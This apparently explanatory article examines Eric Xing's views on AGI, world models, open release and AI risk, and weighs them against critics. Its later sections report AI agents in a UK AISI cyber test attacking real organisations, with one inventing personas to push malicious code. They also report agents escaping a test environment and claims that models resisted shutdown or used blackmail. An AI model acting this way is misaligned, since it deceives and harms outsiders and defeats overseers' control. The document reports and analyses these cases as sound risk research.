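# Eric Xing's public views on open-source AI, AGI and AI risk

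## Who Eric Xing is and where he has stated his views

Eric P. Xing is a Chinese-American computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He is president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2021 he has argued publicly that today's AI is far from general intelligence, that talk of human extinction is unscientific, and that developers should release their models openly.

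Xing earned an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate in molecular biology and biochemistry at Rutgers, and then a second doctorate, in computer science, at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the biography in MBZUAI's *Commencement 2026* (2026). He has been a professor at Carnegie Mellon since 2004. He told Ian Krietzberg, host of the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, that he still does all his former work there except classroom teaching. His research covers statistical methods for machine learning and the large computing systems that run them. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, from January 2026, credits him with more than 500 papers and 89,000 citations.

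He was also the founder, chairman and chief scientist of Petuum, according to bepress' *About Eric P. Xing*. Petuum built a standard platform for developing industrial AI, and the World Economic Forum named it a Technology Pioneer in 2018. He is now co-founder and chief scientist of GenBio AI, which builds AI models of living systems and aims to test drugs on simulated cells before real ones.

### MBZUAI and its neighbours

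The UAE government founded MBZUAI by decree in 2019. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing says that he accepted the presidency in 2020 and that the university has "full sponsorship from the UAE government" and full autonomy in its research. The first master's students started in January 2021.

By his own account, Xing's interview trip to the UAE was his last journey before the pandemic closed the borders, and he treated it more as an exchange of ideas than a job interview. When he received an offer, his former doctoral adviser at Berkeley, the statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan, urged him to take it seriously, partly because bigger science needs bigger resources. Others warned him that it could ruin his career. He told Krietzberg that he took about a year to decide. He reached Abu Dhabi the day before the first class opened and addressed the class over Zoom from a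 borrowed room. The university had fewer than a dozen faculty at the time. By August 2026 it had 140, and more than 900 students, according to a Chinese-language news item, *阿布扎比人工智能大学开启新学年* (2026).

Unlike most universities, MBZUAI trains its own large AI models, mostly at its Institute of Foundation Models. The institute built PAN, a world model, which simulates how an environment changes in response to actions so that an agent can plan in it. The university also has a family of language models called K2. In a Fortune interview, *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025), Xing describes MBZUAI as "Bell Labs plus a university", referring to the former research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

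G42, a state-backed AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, is separate from the university, but some of its leaders sit on the university's board. In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, named a new board of trustees, as MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute board of trustees* (2025) records. Its nine members include Xing as well as Peng Xiao, G42's group chief executive, and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. The chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala, a sovereign investment firm worth $385 billion, and joined G42's board when Mubadala invested in G42 in 2020. In March 2024 G42 and Mubadala set up MGX, which invests in AI, and four of MGX's five directors now sit on the university's board.

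The two organisations also do business together. In February 2026 MBZUAI announced that it would install a large supercomputer in India with G42, Cerebras (a chip company) and an Indian state computing centre. Peng Xiao was still running G42 in October 2026, when he said the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

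### What he has at stake

Xing leads an institution that publishes open models, so any law against open release would restrict his university's work. The UAE funds that work, and Goldman describes the country as using open-source research to build soft power. Xing did not hide this from her and called the university an "ambassador center" for American research norms in the Middle East.

Openness also helps Xing in his dealings with the US government. In the 2024 Q&A, he responds to suspicions about Chinese influence at MBZUAI. Asked about the university's access to advanced chips that the United States bars from export to China, he says that MBZUAI buys its chips legally and that its projects are open-source. A Gulf university that depends on American chips has good reason to show that it is hiding nothing. Xing also receives US government research money, though he says it comes through Carnegie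 Mellon and pays for work he does in the United States.

GenBio AI gives him a narrower interest. Biology is one of the first fields that people who fear the misuse of AI look at, and rules on biological models could affect his company directly. His technical views also have a commercial side. He says in public that language models are running into limits and that world models come next, and both his company and his university make world models. In MBZUAI's *Beyond language* (2026), he says that GenBio now designs drugs with a world model instead of large language models.

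Some of these incentives conflict, though. Xing founded two AI companies and heads an AI university, and he could probably raise more money by saying that human-level AI was two years away, but he says the opposite. He is also open about most of these ties, but they are still a reason to check his claims against evidence from people with less at stake.

### The terms of the argument

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples.

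Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Xing finds the term ambiguous, and he told Krietzberg that he regrets even the name "artificial intelligence", because intelligence is a subjective impression that no engineer can build to. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or irreversible ruin. An accident that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, and people on both sides of this debate sometimes confuse the two.

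Companies use "open" to mean two different things. Training a model adjusts a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its makers have published the data and training code. A fully open model comes with the weights, the training data, the code, the logs and the training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

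Suppose a researcher suspects that a model assumes American customs when it answers questions in Arabic about marriage or inheritance. If the model is open-weight, she can download it, test it with thousands of questions on her own machines and measure the bias. She can even retrain the model to reduce the bias, but she can't find out where it came from. With a fully open model, she can search the training data to see, for example, whether much of the Arabic text was machine-translated from English. She can also test the training checkpoints to find when the bias appeared and, if she has enough computing power, train the model again without the suspect text. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) lists the influence of training data on a model's cultural assumptions among the things researchers can't study with weights alone. James Landay, who directs that institute, calls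 open weights "open distribution" and says that almost every laboratory, American or Chinese, stops there.

### The debate he joined in 2023

Xing gave interviews about AI before chatbots were widely used, but the argument he is now known for took shape in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and followed it with GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including several of the field's best-known researchers, but the laboratories carried on. In November the British government brought ministers, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration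 that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

Xing published his reply that month as an op-ed in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National and on the World Economic Forum's website. The Forum's version is titled *The RenAIssance: Why AI marks a resurgence of empiricism*, and its summary contrasts dystopian portrayals of AI with a coming "Age of Empowerment".

Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari come up repeatedly as Xing's opponents, and Yann LeCun as something closer to a rival. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, signed the March letter and warns that people may misuse advanced AI, turn it into a weapon, concentrate power with it or lose control of it. Harari, a historian, also signed the letter. He argues that even simple AI has already changed society through finance and social media, while hardly anyone thinks about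 its effects over decades or centuries. LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Xing that LLMs alone will not reach human-level intelligence and that extinction fears are overblown, but he wants to build world models differently.

### His statements, in order

The Deep View interview is Xing's longest statement and the most difficult to assign a date to. The episode is undated, but its show notes link to MBZUAI's *President’s address to the Class of 2024* (2024), which he gave on 6 June of that year. Xing also mentions having tested "the latest strawberry", and Strawberry was the code name of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. He speaks of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as something an LLM might win one day, and Goldman reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The interview therefore took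 place between September 2024 and July 2025, most likely in the last months of 2024, because he calls Strawberry the latest model.

The transcript is machine-generated, so its wording also needs care. It prints "bricks" where Xing plainly means "brakes" and "word model" where he means "world model". It also turns "next-word prediction", his best-known description of what an LLM does, into "next world prediction", which could confuse readers because the interview is about world models.

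Accounts from MBZUAI's press office have a different problem, which is that they are friendly to Xing. The office wrote up, on the university's site, his public discussion with Abu Dhabi's Department of Community Development, held soon after the launch of the university's bilingual model Jais. It also wrote up his panel with Bengio, Harari and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi at the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos. MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026) quotes Xing at length and gives Bengio and Harari about a sentence each, so it is good evidence of what he said but not of how well he answered them. The account of his May 2025 lecture at Columbia University comes from his hosts, Columbia Engineering, who were also friendly. *President’s address to the Class of 2026* (Xing, 2026) is the full text of his speech to graduates in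 May 2026, though most of it concerns what a university is for.

| Date | Statement | Form | Reliability of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Wired Middle East | Magazine interview | Edited for print; predates ChatGPT |
| Second half of 2023, no exact date | Department of Community Development, Abu Dhabi | Public discussion | Summary by MBZUAI |
| November 2023 | The National and the World Economic Forum | Op-ed | High: his own signed text |
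| 6 June 2024 | Address to the Class of 2024 | Speech | High: text from MBZUAI |
| 12 September 2024 | University Q&A | Written answers | His answers, but MBZUAI chose the questions |
| Probably late 2024 | The Deep View, with Krietzberg | Long podcast interview | Complete, with many transcription errors |
| May 2025 | Columbia University | Lecture | Host's write-up, by Columbia Engineering |
| 22 July 2025 | Fortune, with Goldman | Interview over Zoom | Short quotations that the reporter selected |
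| January 2026 | Davos panel | Debate | Selected quotations from MBZUAI |
| January 2026 | The Innovator | Interview at Davos | Edited questions and answers |
| March 2026 | DataFramed | Podcast interview | Unscripted speech; the audio is the authority |
| April 2026 | The Washington Post | Interview | Second-hand, through MBZUAI |
| 7 May 2026 | Address to the Class of 2026 | Speech | High: full text from Xing |

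The op-ed is the best evidence of his considered position on risk, since he wrote it himself and had time to choose his words. The podcasts are better sources for his reasoning and for what he admits he doesn't know. Several of his claims are about what models could not do at the time, so their dates matter. The models he was describing in 2024 are now two years old.

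## Why Xing thinks today's AI is far from general intelligence

### Capabilities instead of intelligence

Xing objects to the word "intelligence" because whether something seems intelligent depends on how much the observer knows. He asked Krietzberg to imagine that he had a calculator hidden in his hand. People who had never heard of calculators would think his instant square roots were brilliant, but they would be less impressed once they saw the device.

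Xing told an audience at Columbia that the argument over whether LLMs contain the makings of AGI was "misguided", according to *For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence* (Currin, 2025). He would rather ask what a system can do. A fine musician, for example, may struggle with mathematics, and it is not much use to ask whether such a person is intelligent.

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to defining AGI along these lines. It defines the optimal agent as the one that best achieves its goals across all environments, and asks whether a single system could do household chores, complete a risky expedition and manage a company, as a single human brain can. The definition doesn't require the agent to resemble a human. When Harari said at Davos that asking when AI will reach human intelligence is like asking when aeroplanes will be like birds, Xing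 added that aeroplanes shouldn't be like birds.

In his 2023 op-ed, Xing also argued that growth curves are bounded, and said he saw no evidence that existing methods would reach AGI without "major paradigm disruptions". The claim that growth is bounded is hard to dispute, since bacteria that double every half hour would outweigh the Earth within three days if they didn't run out of food. The limit for AI could still be far above human ability, however, and Xing admitted to Krietzberg that nobody could yet see where AI would level off.

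In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task a model completes half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, and the trend showed no sign of a limit. METR measures length by the hours of skilled human work a task takes, and the tasks mostly involved software.

### Four levels

At Davos in January 2026, Xing divided intelligence into four levels. The automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) has some garbled names, but his examples are clear.

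Today's LLMs have what Xing calls textual intelligence, or "book knowledge". It covers anything that fits on a page or a screen, including pictures and video.

Xing needed physical intelligence a week earlier, while hiking in the Austrian Alps. He had consulted GPT and Google, collected the training guides and carried a map. But the snow was too deep, the weather turned bad and he could no longer see the path, so he had to rely on himself. A system with physical intelligence could make a plan for such a situation, carry it out and change it as conditions changed.

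Social intelligence is the ability to work with others. Xing said that nobody had yet seen two LLMs collaborate. He said a model has no definition of a self, so two models can't compare their limits and divide a job between them. He concluded that no one could ask an LLM to help run a company or a country.

The last level is curiosity, which Xing calls philosophical intelligence "for the lack of good name". A model at this level would explore the world, look for its own data and explain things without being asked. Xing expects the first definite signs of identity and agency to appear here, but he said "we are very far from there".

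The other panellists gave reasons to doubt that abilities develop in this order. Choi called current AI "jagged" because it excels at bar exams and Olympiad problems, but people wouldn't trust it with a tax return, since it might click the wrong button. Bengio said that current systems already have sub-goals that nobody chose, and that some have tried to avoid being shut down. On Xing's scale, such behaviour shouldn't appear until the fourth level, but Bengio was describing models that Xing places on the first.

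### What a world model is for

Xing thinks AI needs a world model to move beyond textual intelligence. He told Krietzberg that no book explains how to pour a glass of water, so a system that can't simulate the world can't teach anyone to do it. He thinks an agent also needs perception, goals and beliefs, and he expects each of these to require a different model architecture.

A world model takes the current state of the world, s, and an action, a, and gives the probability of each possible next state, s′, which Xing and colleagues write as p(s′ | s, a). An agent uses it to plan as follows:

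1. An encoder turns what the agent sees into an estimate of the current state.
2. The agent proposes an action, and the world model predicts the state that would follow. The agent then proposes another action from there, and so on for as many steps as it wants to look ahead.
3. The agent does the same for other sequences of actions.
4. A critic scores how much progress each sequence makes towards the goal, and the agent acts on the best one.

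In symbols, the agent chooses the actions that maximise the expected value of Σ γₖ r(g, ŝₖ) + γ_T V(ŝ_T), where r is the reward for reaching a predicted state ŝ when the goal is g, γ gives later rewards less weight, and V estimates what the agent can still gain after the simulation stops at time T. In the paper's example, someone sees a person crying and wonders whether to help. Before deciding, the onlooker imagines that the person might stop crying, or keep crying but be grateful, or that helping might be exhausting. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, planned in a similar way, but its world model was trivial because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does.

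Xing thinks most systems that companies call world models are really video generators. Sora, OpenAI's video model, produces a fixed clip and gives the user no way to try a different action halfway through. At Davos he suggested testing a video model by asking it to turn the camera through 360 degrees and checking whether the view at the end matches the view at the start. He said there was no guarantee that it would.

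### The dispute with Yann LeCun

At a 2026 spring school in Benguerir, Morocco, LeCun and Xing debated how to build world models. French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?* summarises both positions. LeCun and Xing disagree mainly about how to check a world model's predictions while it is learning.

Suppose a model is given a video of a car driving under trees and has to predict the next second. LeCun objects to making it generate that second of video because the world is only partly predictable. No model can work out where every leaf will be, and LeCun (2025) writes in his lecture slides that generative models "must predict every detail of the world". His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), does not generate the frames. An encoder converts the present frame into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the list that the encoder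 will produce for the next frame. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one. Since the encoder can leave out the leaves, the model can focus on predicting the car.

Xing's architecture, generative latent prediction (GLP), also makes its prediction in this internal form, but a decoder then turns the prediction back into video, and training compares that video with what really happened. He has two reasons for the extra step. The first is that JEPA can make perfect predictions without learning anything, if its encoder gives every frame the same list of numbers. JEPA's designers add penalties to prevent this, but *PAN* (Liu, Gu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on which Xing is the senior author, describes them as difficult to tune.

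The other, practical reason is that a comparison with the real video would reveal mistakes that a comparison between two internal lists may miss. If the encoder drops something important, such as the brake lights of the car in front, the lights are missing from both lists. People can also watch the decoded video to see what the model predicts, which makes the model easier to inspect and steer.

Xing and LeCun also disagree about language as training data. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes of visual data, compared with about 90 trillion bytes in all the text used to train an LLM, and he would train world models on sensory data. Xing and colleagues reply that most video is repetitive, while people have compressed their experience into language over many generations, including concepts such as justice and regret that have no direct equivalent in video.

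They also defend representing the world with words or word-like tokens. In support, they prove that however small the difference between two sensor readings, some language with a finite vocabulary can describe them differently if its sentences are long enough. Lengthening sentences is also a more efficient way to add possible descriptions than enlarging the vocabulary. With 1,000 words and ten-word sentences, adding one word to each sentence allows a thousand times as many sentences. To get the same increase without longer sentences, the vocabulary would have to roughly double. The theorem proves that such a language exists, but not that training will produce it.

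Both men could be wrong about the need for a new architecture. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a neural network, given enough video, 3D simulation and other data.

### PAN and its results

PAN is MBZUAI's attempt to build GLP. Its encoder and its backbone, the part that predicts the next state, both come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles text and images. The user types an action, such as putting a bowl in the oven, and the backbone produces 256 lists of numbers that represent what happens next. The decoder, which the team adapted from Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter video generator Wan2.1, turns these into a short video clip. PAN then takes the next action and continues from there. The team trained PAN on 8 million captioned clips, about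 4,500 hours of video.

The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. PAN works on two consecutive pieces of video at once, with the earlier piece half the denoising process ahead. It therefore generates the later piece from a blurred version of the earlier one, carrying over the scene and the direction of movement without copying every pixel. This is a partial concession to LeCun's point, because the blurring is there to stop the model from depending on incidental detail.

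PAN is only a partial test of Xing's theory. He said at Davos that current world models rely on a "wrong architecture" descended from the LLM, but PAN's backbone is a language model. His team also froze that model and its encoder during training, so the encoder could not learn from reconstruction errors to keep important details, which is the main benefit claimed for GLP. Xing also recommends mixing word-like tokens with continuous numbers, which the team has left for future work.

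*World Reasoning Arena* (Gao, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared PAN with eight other systems. Xing is also an author of this paper, and his team built the benchmark. The first two columns below show how well each model simulates a requested action by a person or robot, and a requested change to the scene, such as rain. The next two show smoothness and consistency over a long series of actions. "One robot step" is the share of single robot actions whose result the model predicted correctly. For the last two columns, OpenAI's o3 proposed actions, the world model simulated them and o3 chose between the results. The figures are changes in o3's success rate, in percentage points, compared with o3 working alone.

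| Model | Agent action | Scene change | Smoothness | Consistency | One robot step | Household planning | Tabletop planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 70.3 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 64.1 | 56.1 | +26.7 | +23.4 |
| MiniMax | 72.3 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 57.2 | – | – | – |
| KLING | 51.0 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 59.2 | – | – | – |
| Gen-3 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| Cosmos 2 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 17.3 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 0 | +4.3 |
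| Cosmos 1 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 54.0 | 7.8 | +6.7 | −2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | – | – | – | – | 15.5 | −6.7 | +10.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 65.0 | 39.3 | 20.5 | 37.6 | – | – | – |
| Wan 2.1 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 11.1 | 35.8 | – | – | – |

The comparison with Wan 2.1 is the most informative, because PAN's decoder started out as that model. Over nine actions, Wan 2.1's consistency fell from about 90% to 30%, while PAN's declined slowly and was the highest of any model after the third action. This is evidence that the team's additions help with long simulations. MiniMax, a commercial video generator, still beat PAN at simulating individual actions.

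The planning results come from only 15 household scenarios and 47 tabletop ones, so PAN's gains amount to four and eleven extra successes, respectively.

They are also weak evidence in the dispute with LeCun. V-JEPA 2, Meta's JEPA model, doesn't accept instructions in words, so Gao and colleagues attached a text encoder and retrained it. On the robot steps, human judges assessed PAN's videos, while V-JEPA 2 was scored on the similarity of its internal representations. V-JEPA 2 scored 15.5% on this task, which the benchmark describes as a choice between four outcomes, so random guessing would score 25%. Its low score may therefore reflect a poor adaptation more than a poor design.

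*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), a paper from outside Xing's team, reports less encouraging results. Agents with access to a world model hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted the simulations. A good simulator may be of limited use until agents learn when to consult it and how much to trust it.

### How his predictions have held up

Xing correctly told Krietzberg that next-word prediction was enough to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Two companies' models reached that level in July 2025. At Columbia, he predicted that LLMs would eventually give satisfactory answers to "anything describable through language". He gave no date, so this prediction is hard to disprove.

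His statements about AI's limits have proved less accurate. In the Krietzberg interview he said that the GPTs of the time couldn't plan a trip with flights and hotels well, and that running a shop or a company would take about a hundred steps of reasoning. By March 2025, in METR's tests, the best public models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. An hour of programming involves many interdependent steps, so the number of steps was already less of a barrier than he had suggested.

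Xing's claim about collaboration, which Harari called "wonderful news" at Davos and hoped was true, was doubtful when Xing made it. Since 2023, researchers had been building systems in which several LLM agents share a job. MetaGPT, for example, gives its agents software-company roles such as product manager and engineer. Xing could answer that people wrote those roles in advance, and that he meant models that understand each other as humans do. Even so, agents were dividing up programming work while world models were still, in his words, "very primitive", so his levels are better read as a list of different abilities than as stages reached in order.

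The evidence on physical tasks supports Xing's view more clearly. He told Krietzberg that a robot able to do all the housework was many years away, and his own team's results suggest that the simulation part of the problem, at least, is far from solved. PAN had the best score for predicting a single robot action but got 44% wrong, and no model reached 60 on changes to a scene. Liu and colleagues add that typed instructions can't convey the continuous control of force that delicate handling requires, and that PAN sometimes invents objects in long simulations.

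## Whether AI could cause a catastrophe

### The dangers he accepts

Xing warned about AI more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In an interview for Wired Middle East's *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university wants to defuse a tech* (2021), he said that laboratories were building "monster models" without knowing what they would do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Google had trained a model with 1.6 trillion. Xing thought a model a hundredth of the size might do the same job. He said that physicists can state the power of a nuclear bomb in tonnes of TNT, but AI researchers had no such measure and kept building bigger bombs anyway. Engineers can usually find the cause of a plane crash because they understand every part of the aircraft, he said, but AI researchers couldn't do that with their models and found the work too tedious and unrewarding to try.

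The disaster Xing had in mind was an industrial accident. A model that advises a power plant might give a crazy recommendation, and the staff might not notice. Even if people died, he would call it an accident, as he would if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, because the cause would be a bug rather than intent. He thought a *Terminator* scenario, in which machines set out to exterminate people, was technically impossible for at least the next few hundred years.

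By the time he spoke to Krietzberg, his main worry was energy. He imagined an AI system told to keep improving at some very difficult goal. It might go on training itself and use so much energy that it caused an environmental disaster. He called this "a real risk" and said that a person must always be able to turn such a system off.

This is closer to his opponents' position than he suggests. At Davos, Choi described the well-known thought experiment of an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and kills everyone to make one more. Xing's runaway system has the same fault, since it keeps pursuing its goal after people want it to stop. But he expects less damage and trusts that people could switch the system off. Bengio is less sure they could, and told the same panel that in experiments some models had been willing to use blackmail to escape human control.

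Xing's early warning is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote later. In 2021 he complained that researchers were making models bigger "before we even understood the smaller ones". In *Ignore the doomerists*, the version of his op-ed that The National printed, Xing (2023) praised AI for moving society away from "an insistence on understanding everything prior to acting". He could reply that the op-ed is about scientific discovery, where a useful pattern in genetic data is worth having before anyone can explain it. But he was also defending chatbots, which grew out of the monster models, and he didn't say whether he still worried about those models.

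### The chain from chatbot to extinction

The op-ed presents the case for extinction as a series of jumps in which a chatbot becomes encyclopaedic, then AGI, then a superintelligence with emotions, consciousness and the ability to reproduce, and finally destroys humanity. Xing compares this to watching a cyclist go faster, first with training and then with a motor, and concluding that the bicycle will eventually fly. He says each jump needs a scientific breakthrough that is "likely impossible". He also mocks the killing methods that speakers suggested at an Oxford Union debate, such as making plants give off poisonous gas.

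A chain of this kind is only as probable as all its links together:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(superintelligence, given AGI) × P(it turns on us, given superintelligence) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

If each link has a one in ten chance, the chance of all four happening is one in 10,000. If each has an even chance, it is about 6%, which is an enormous risk of human extinction. Xing gives no figures. He shows that extinction would require several things to go wrong, but people who fear it already know that and disagree with him about how likely each one is. The links also affect each other. For example, a system that could do an AI researcher's work would make the next breakthrough more likely.

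Some of the steps Xing describes aren't necessary for a catastrophe. A system doesn't need emotions or consciousness to be dangerous, and Bengio is concerned about goals that nobody chose, whether or not the system feels anything. A person could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to make a weapon, without the AI turning on anyone.

Xing's bicycle analogy is a good argument against assuming that a growth curve will continue forever, but a weaker argument against breakthroughs. Pedalling faster did not lead to flight, but the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, flew after about four years of work on wings, controls and an engine. Xing is attempting a similar breakthrough with his new architectures, and if he succeeds, one of his reasons for not worrying will no longer hold.

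Xing also objects that nobody has defined what it would mean for AI to surpass humans. He writes that microscopes and calculators already surpass us, and that people welcomed them. He is right that there is no single scale, but the danger depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or deceiving a person, and researchers can test those one at a time. Xing himself tends to ask what a system can do, and that question applies equally to dangerous abilities. Microscopes and calculators are also poor comparisons because neither acts on its own.

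He also contrasts AI with what he considers real existential threats, naming Hiroshima, Covid-19 and melting glaciers. None of these has come close to ending humanity. All three have already done visible damage, but if only visible damage made something a threat, nuclear weapons would not have counted as one in 1944.

He then blames management for the 1986 Chernobyl and Challenger disasters and says that people who fear AI ignore human agency. Management did fail. Engineers had warned against launching Challenger in cold weather, for example, and their managers overruled them. But good management was needed only because both machines had serious design faults. If managers can fail this badly with a rocket or a reactor, which engineers understand well, there is little reason to expect them to do better with AI models, whose errors Xing said researchers could not trace.

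### Safety checkpoints

He has since relied most on the op-ed's last premise. He writes that because AI is digital, it has to pass through many more human steps than physics, chemistry or biology before it does harm. In the World Economic Forum version, these steps offer opportunities for "check points and controls". These checkpoints are human, legal or material barriers that a harmful act must pass, not the training checkpoints that developers save.

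Xing told Krietzberg that if a virologist drops a flask, a live virus may escape and spread, but if an AI experiment goes wrong, people can throw away their phones, turn off their computers and go back to living in caves. "We will still survive," he said, although he admitted that this would be very difficult. His argument has some force against the claim that AI could cause extinction, but much less against the claim that it could cause a catastrophe, because hospitals, power grids and food deliveries all depend on computers, and many people would die if these stopped.

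Bengio and Harari questioned the argument in person at Davos. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Xing said that people can look up the idea of a nuclear bomb on Google but can't build one without materials and laboratories. In his view, centuries of government and regulation have put many such barriers in place. He added that AI is only software and has to get out of the computer before it can do physical harm, which is "already one extra checkpoint".

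Bengio answered that humans can do the physical part for the AI, and eventually robots will. Xing replied that humans face checkpoints too, while a virus does not. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, said that everyone on the panel probably wanted good checkpoints but might disagree about whether there were enough, and the conversation moved on.

MBZUAI's account of the panel leaves out Bengio's reply. It also changes the end of Xing's argument. In the transcript, he claims there is one extra checkpoint outside the computer, but the university quotes him as saying that "so many of these checkpoints exist" there.

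Xing's answer to Bengio works well for nuclear weapons, because the materials are scarce, governments guard them, and an AI's human helper would have as much trouble getting them as anyone else. His answer works less well when the helper doesn't know what the help is for, or when the task needs only a computer.

Harari had already raised a different problem, which Xing didn't answer. He said an AI dropped into the African savanna couldn't take over anything, but humans have built systems that run entirely on information, and an AI can operate inside those. He suggested giving a million AIs some money to invest and copying the ones that made a profit. They could come to shape the financial system without being able to walk down a street. He also said that the very simple algorithms behind social media had already, to a large extent, "wrecked the world" within ten years. That claim is sweeping,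 and Harari conceded that other things had contributed, but the point about checkpoints doesn't depend on it. A financial crash or a propaganda campaign can ruin people's lives without any software leaving the computer. Xing had made a similar point in 2021, when he gave social media advertising as an example of AI that was already doing harm.

The two sides came closer at the end of the panel. Xing said he didn't know how to measure the risk of AI and asked Bengio whether developers should stop building such systems or build them while measuring the risk carefully. Xing replied "Absolutely, yeah" when Bengio answered that developers should measure the risk continuously, instead of testing a model once, and that the world needs both technical and societal guardrails.

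Bengio had earlier described one possible technical guardrail, a separate AI trained to make honest predictions. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. People would decide how much risk was acceptable, as they already do for nuclear plants.

### Harm without leaving the computer

Six months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident relevant to this argument. It was testing seven models on a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

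In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately, but the agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

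It is also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation to find out (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026). The model often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in this one.

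Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Earlier that summer, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AISI's agents already had internet access, so they did not break out of anything.

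Xing could fairly point out that a safety checkpoint worked. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The agent also tried to trick people into running its code. This is Bengio's point about human helpers, and Xing's reply to it doesn't cover people who don't know they are helping.

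The incident provides very little evidence about extinction, because the attempts failed and the agent was trying to solve a puzzle. In the chain above, it is some evidence about whether a system will act against people when that helps it reach a goal, but almost none about whether any system could gain the power to kill everyone. It also supports part of what Xing says, because AISI found no hatred of humans behind the attack. The agent deceived people because deception looked useful for the task. Xing told Krietzberg that there were many steps between a capable system and one with "malicious intent", but this agent attacked without malicious intent.

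### What to regulate, and when

Xing wants governments to regulate how AI products are distributed and used. He told Krietzberg that societies have long distinguished between science, technology and products. They regulate products and mostly leave science alone, because shutting down creativity would do too much harm. The United States, for example, has a Food and Drug Administration to control the side effects of medicines. He blames deepfakes and disinformation on the people who make them, and compares AI to a gun, which isn't at fault when someone misuses it.

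The AISI incident is hard to reconcile with either part of this view. A gun doesn't choose its target, but nobody had asked the agent to attack anyone outside the exercise. The incident also happened during research, with versions of the models that customers couldn't buy, so a law that covered only products would not have applied. AISI (2026) considers the findings important beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

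Xing allows one exception. He said his off switch could count as regulation of science, as long as the rule was limited to a grave risk that people could define and measure. Dangerous abilities in unreleased models might qualify, but he has not proposed a rule for them.

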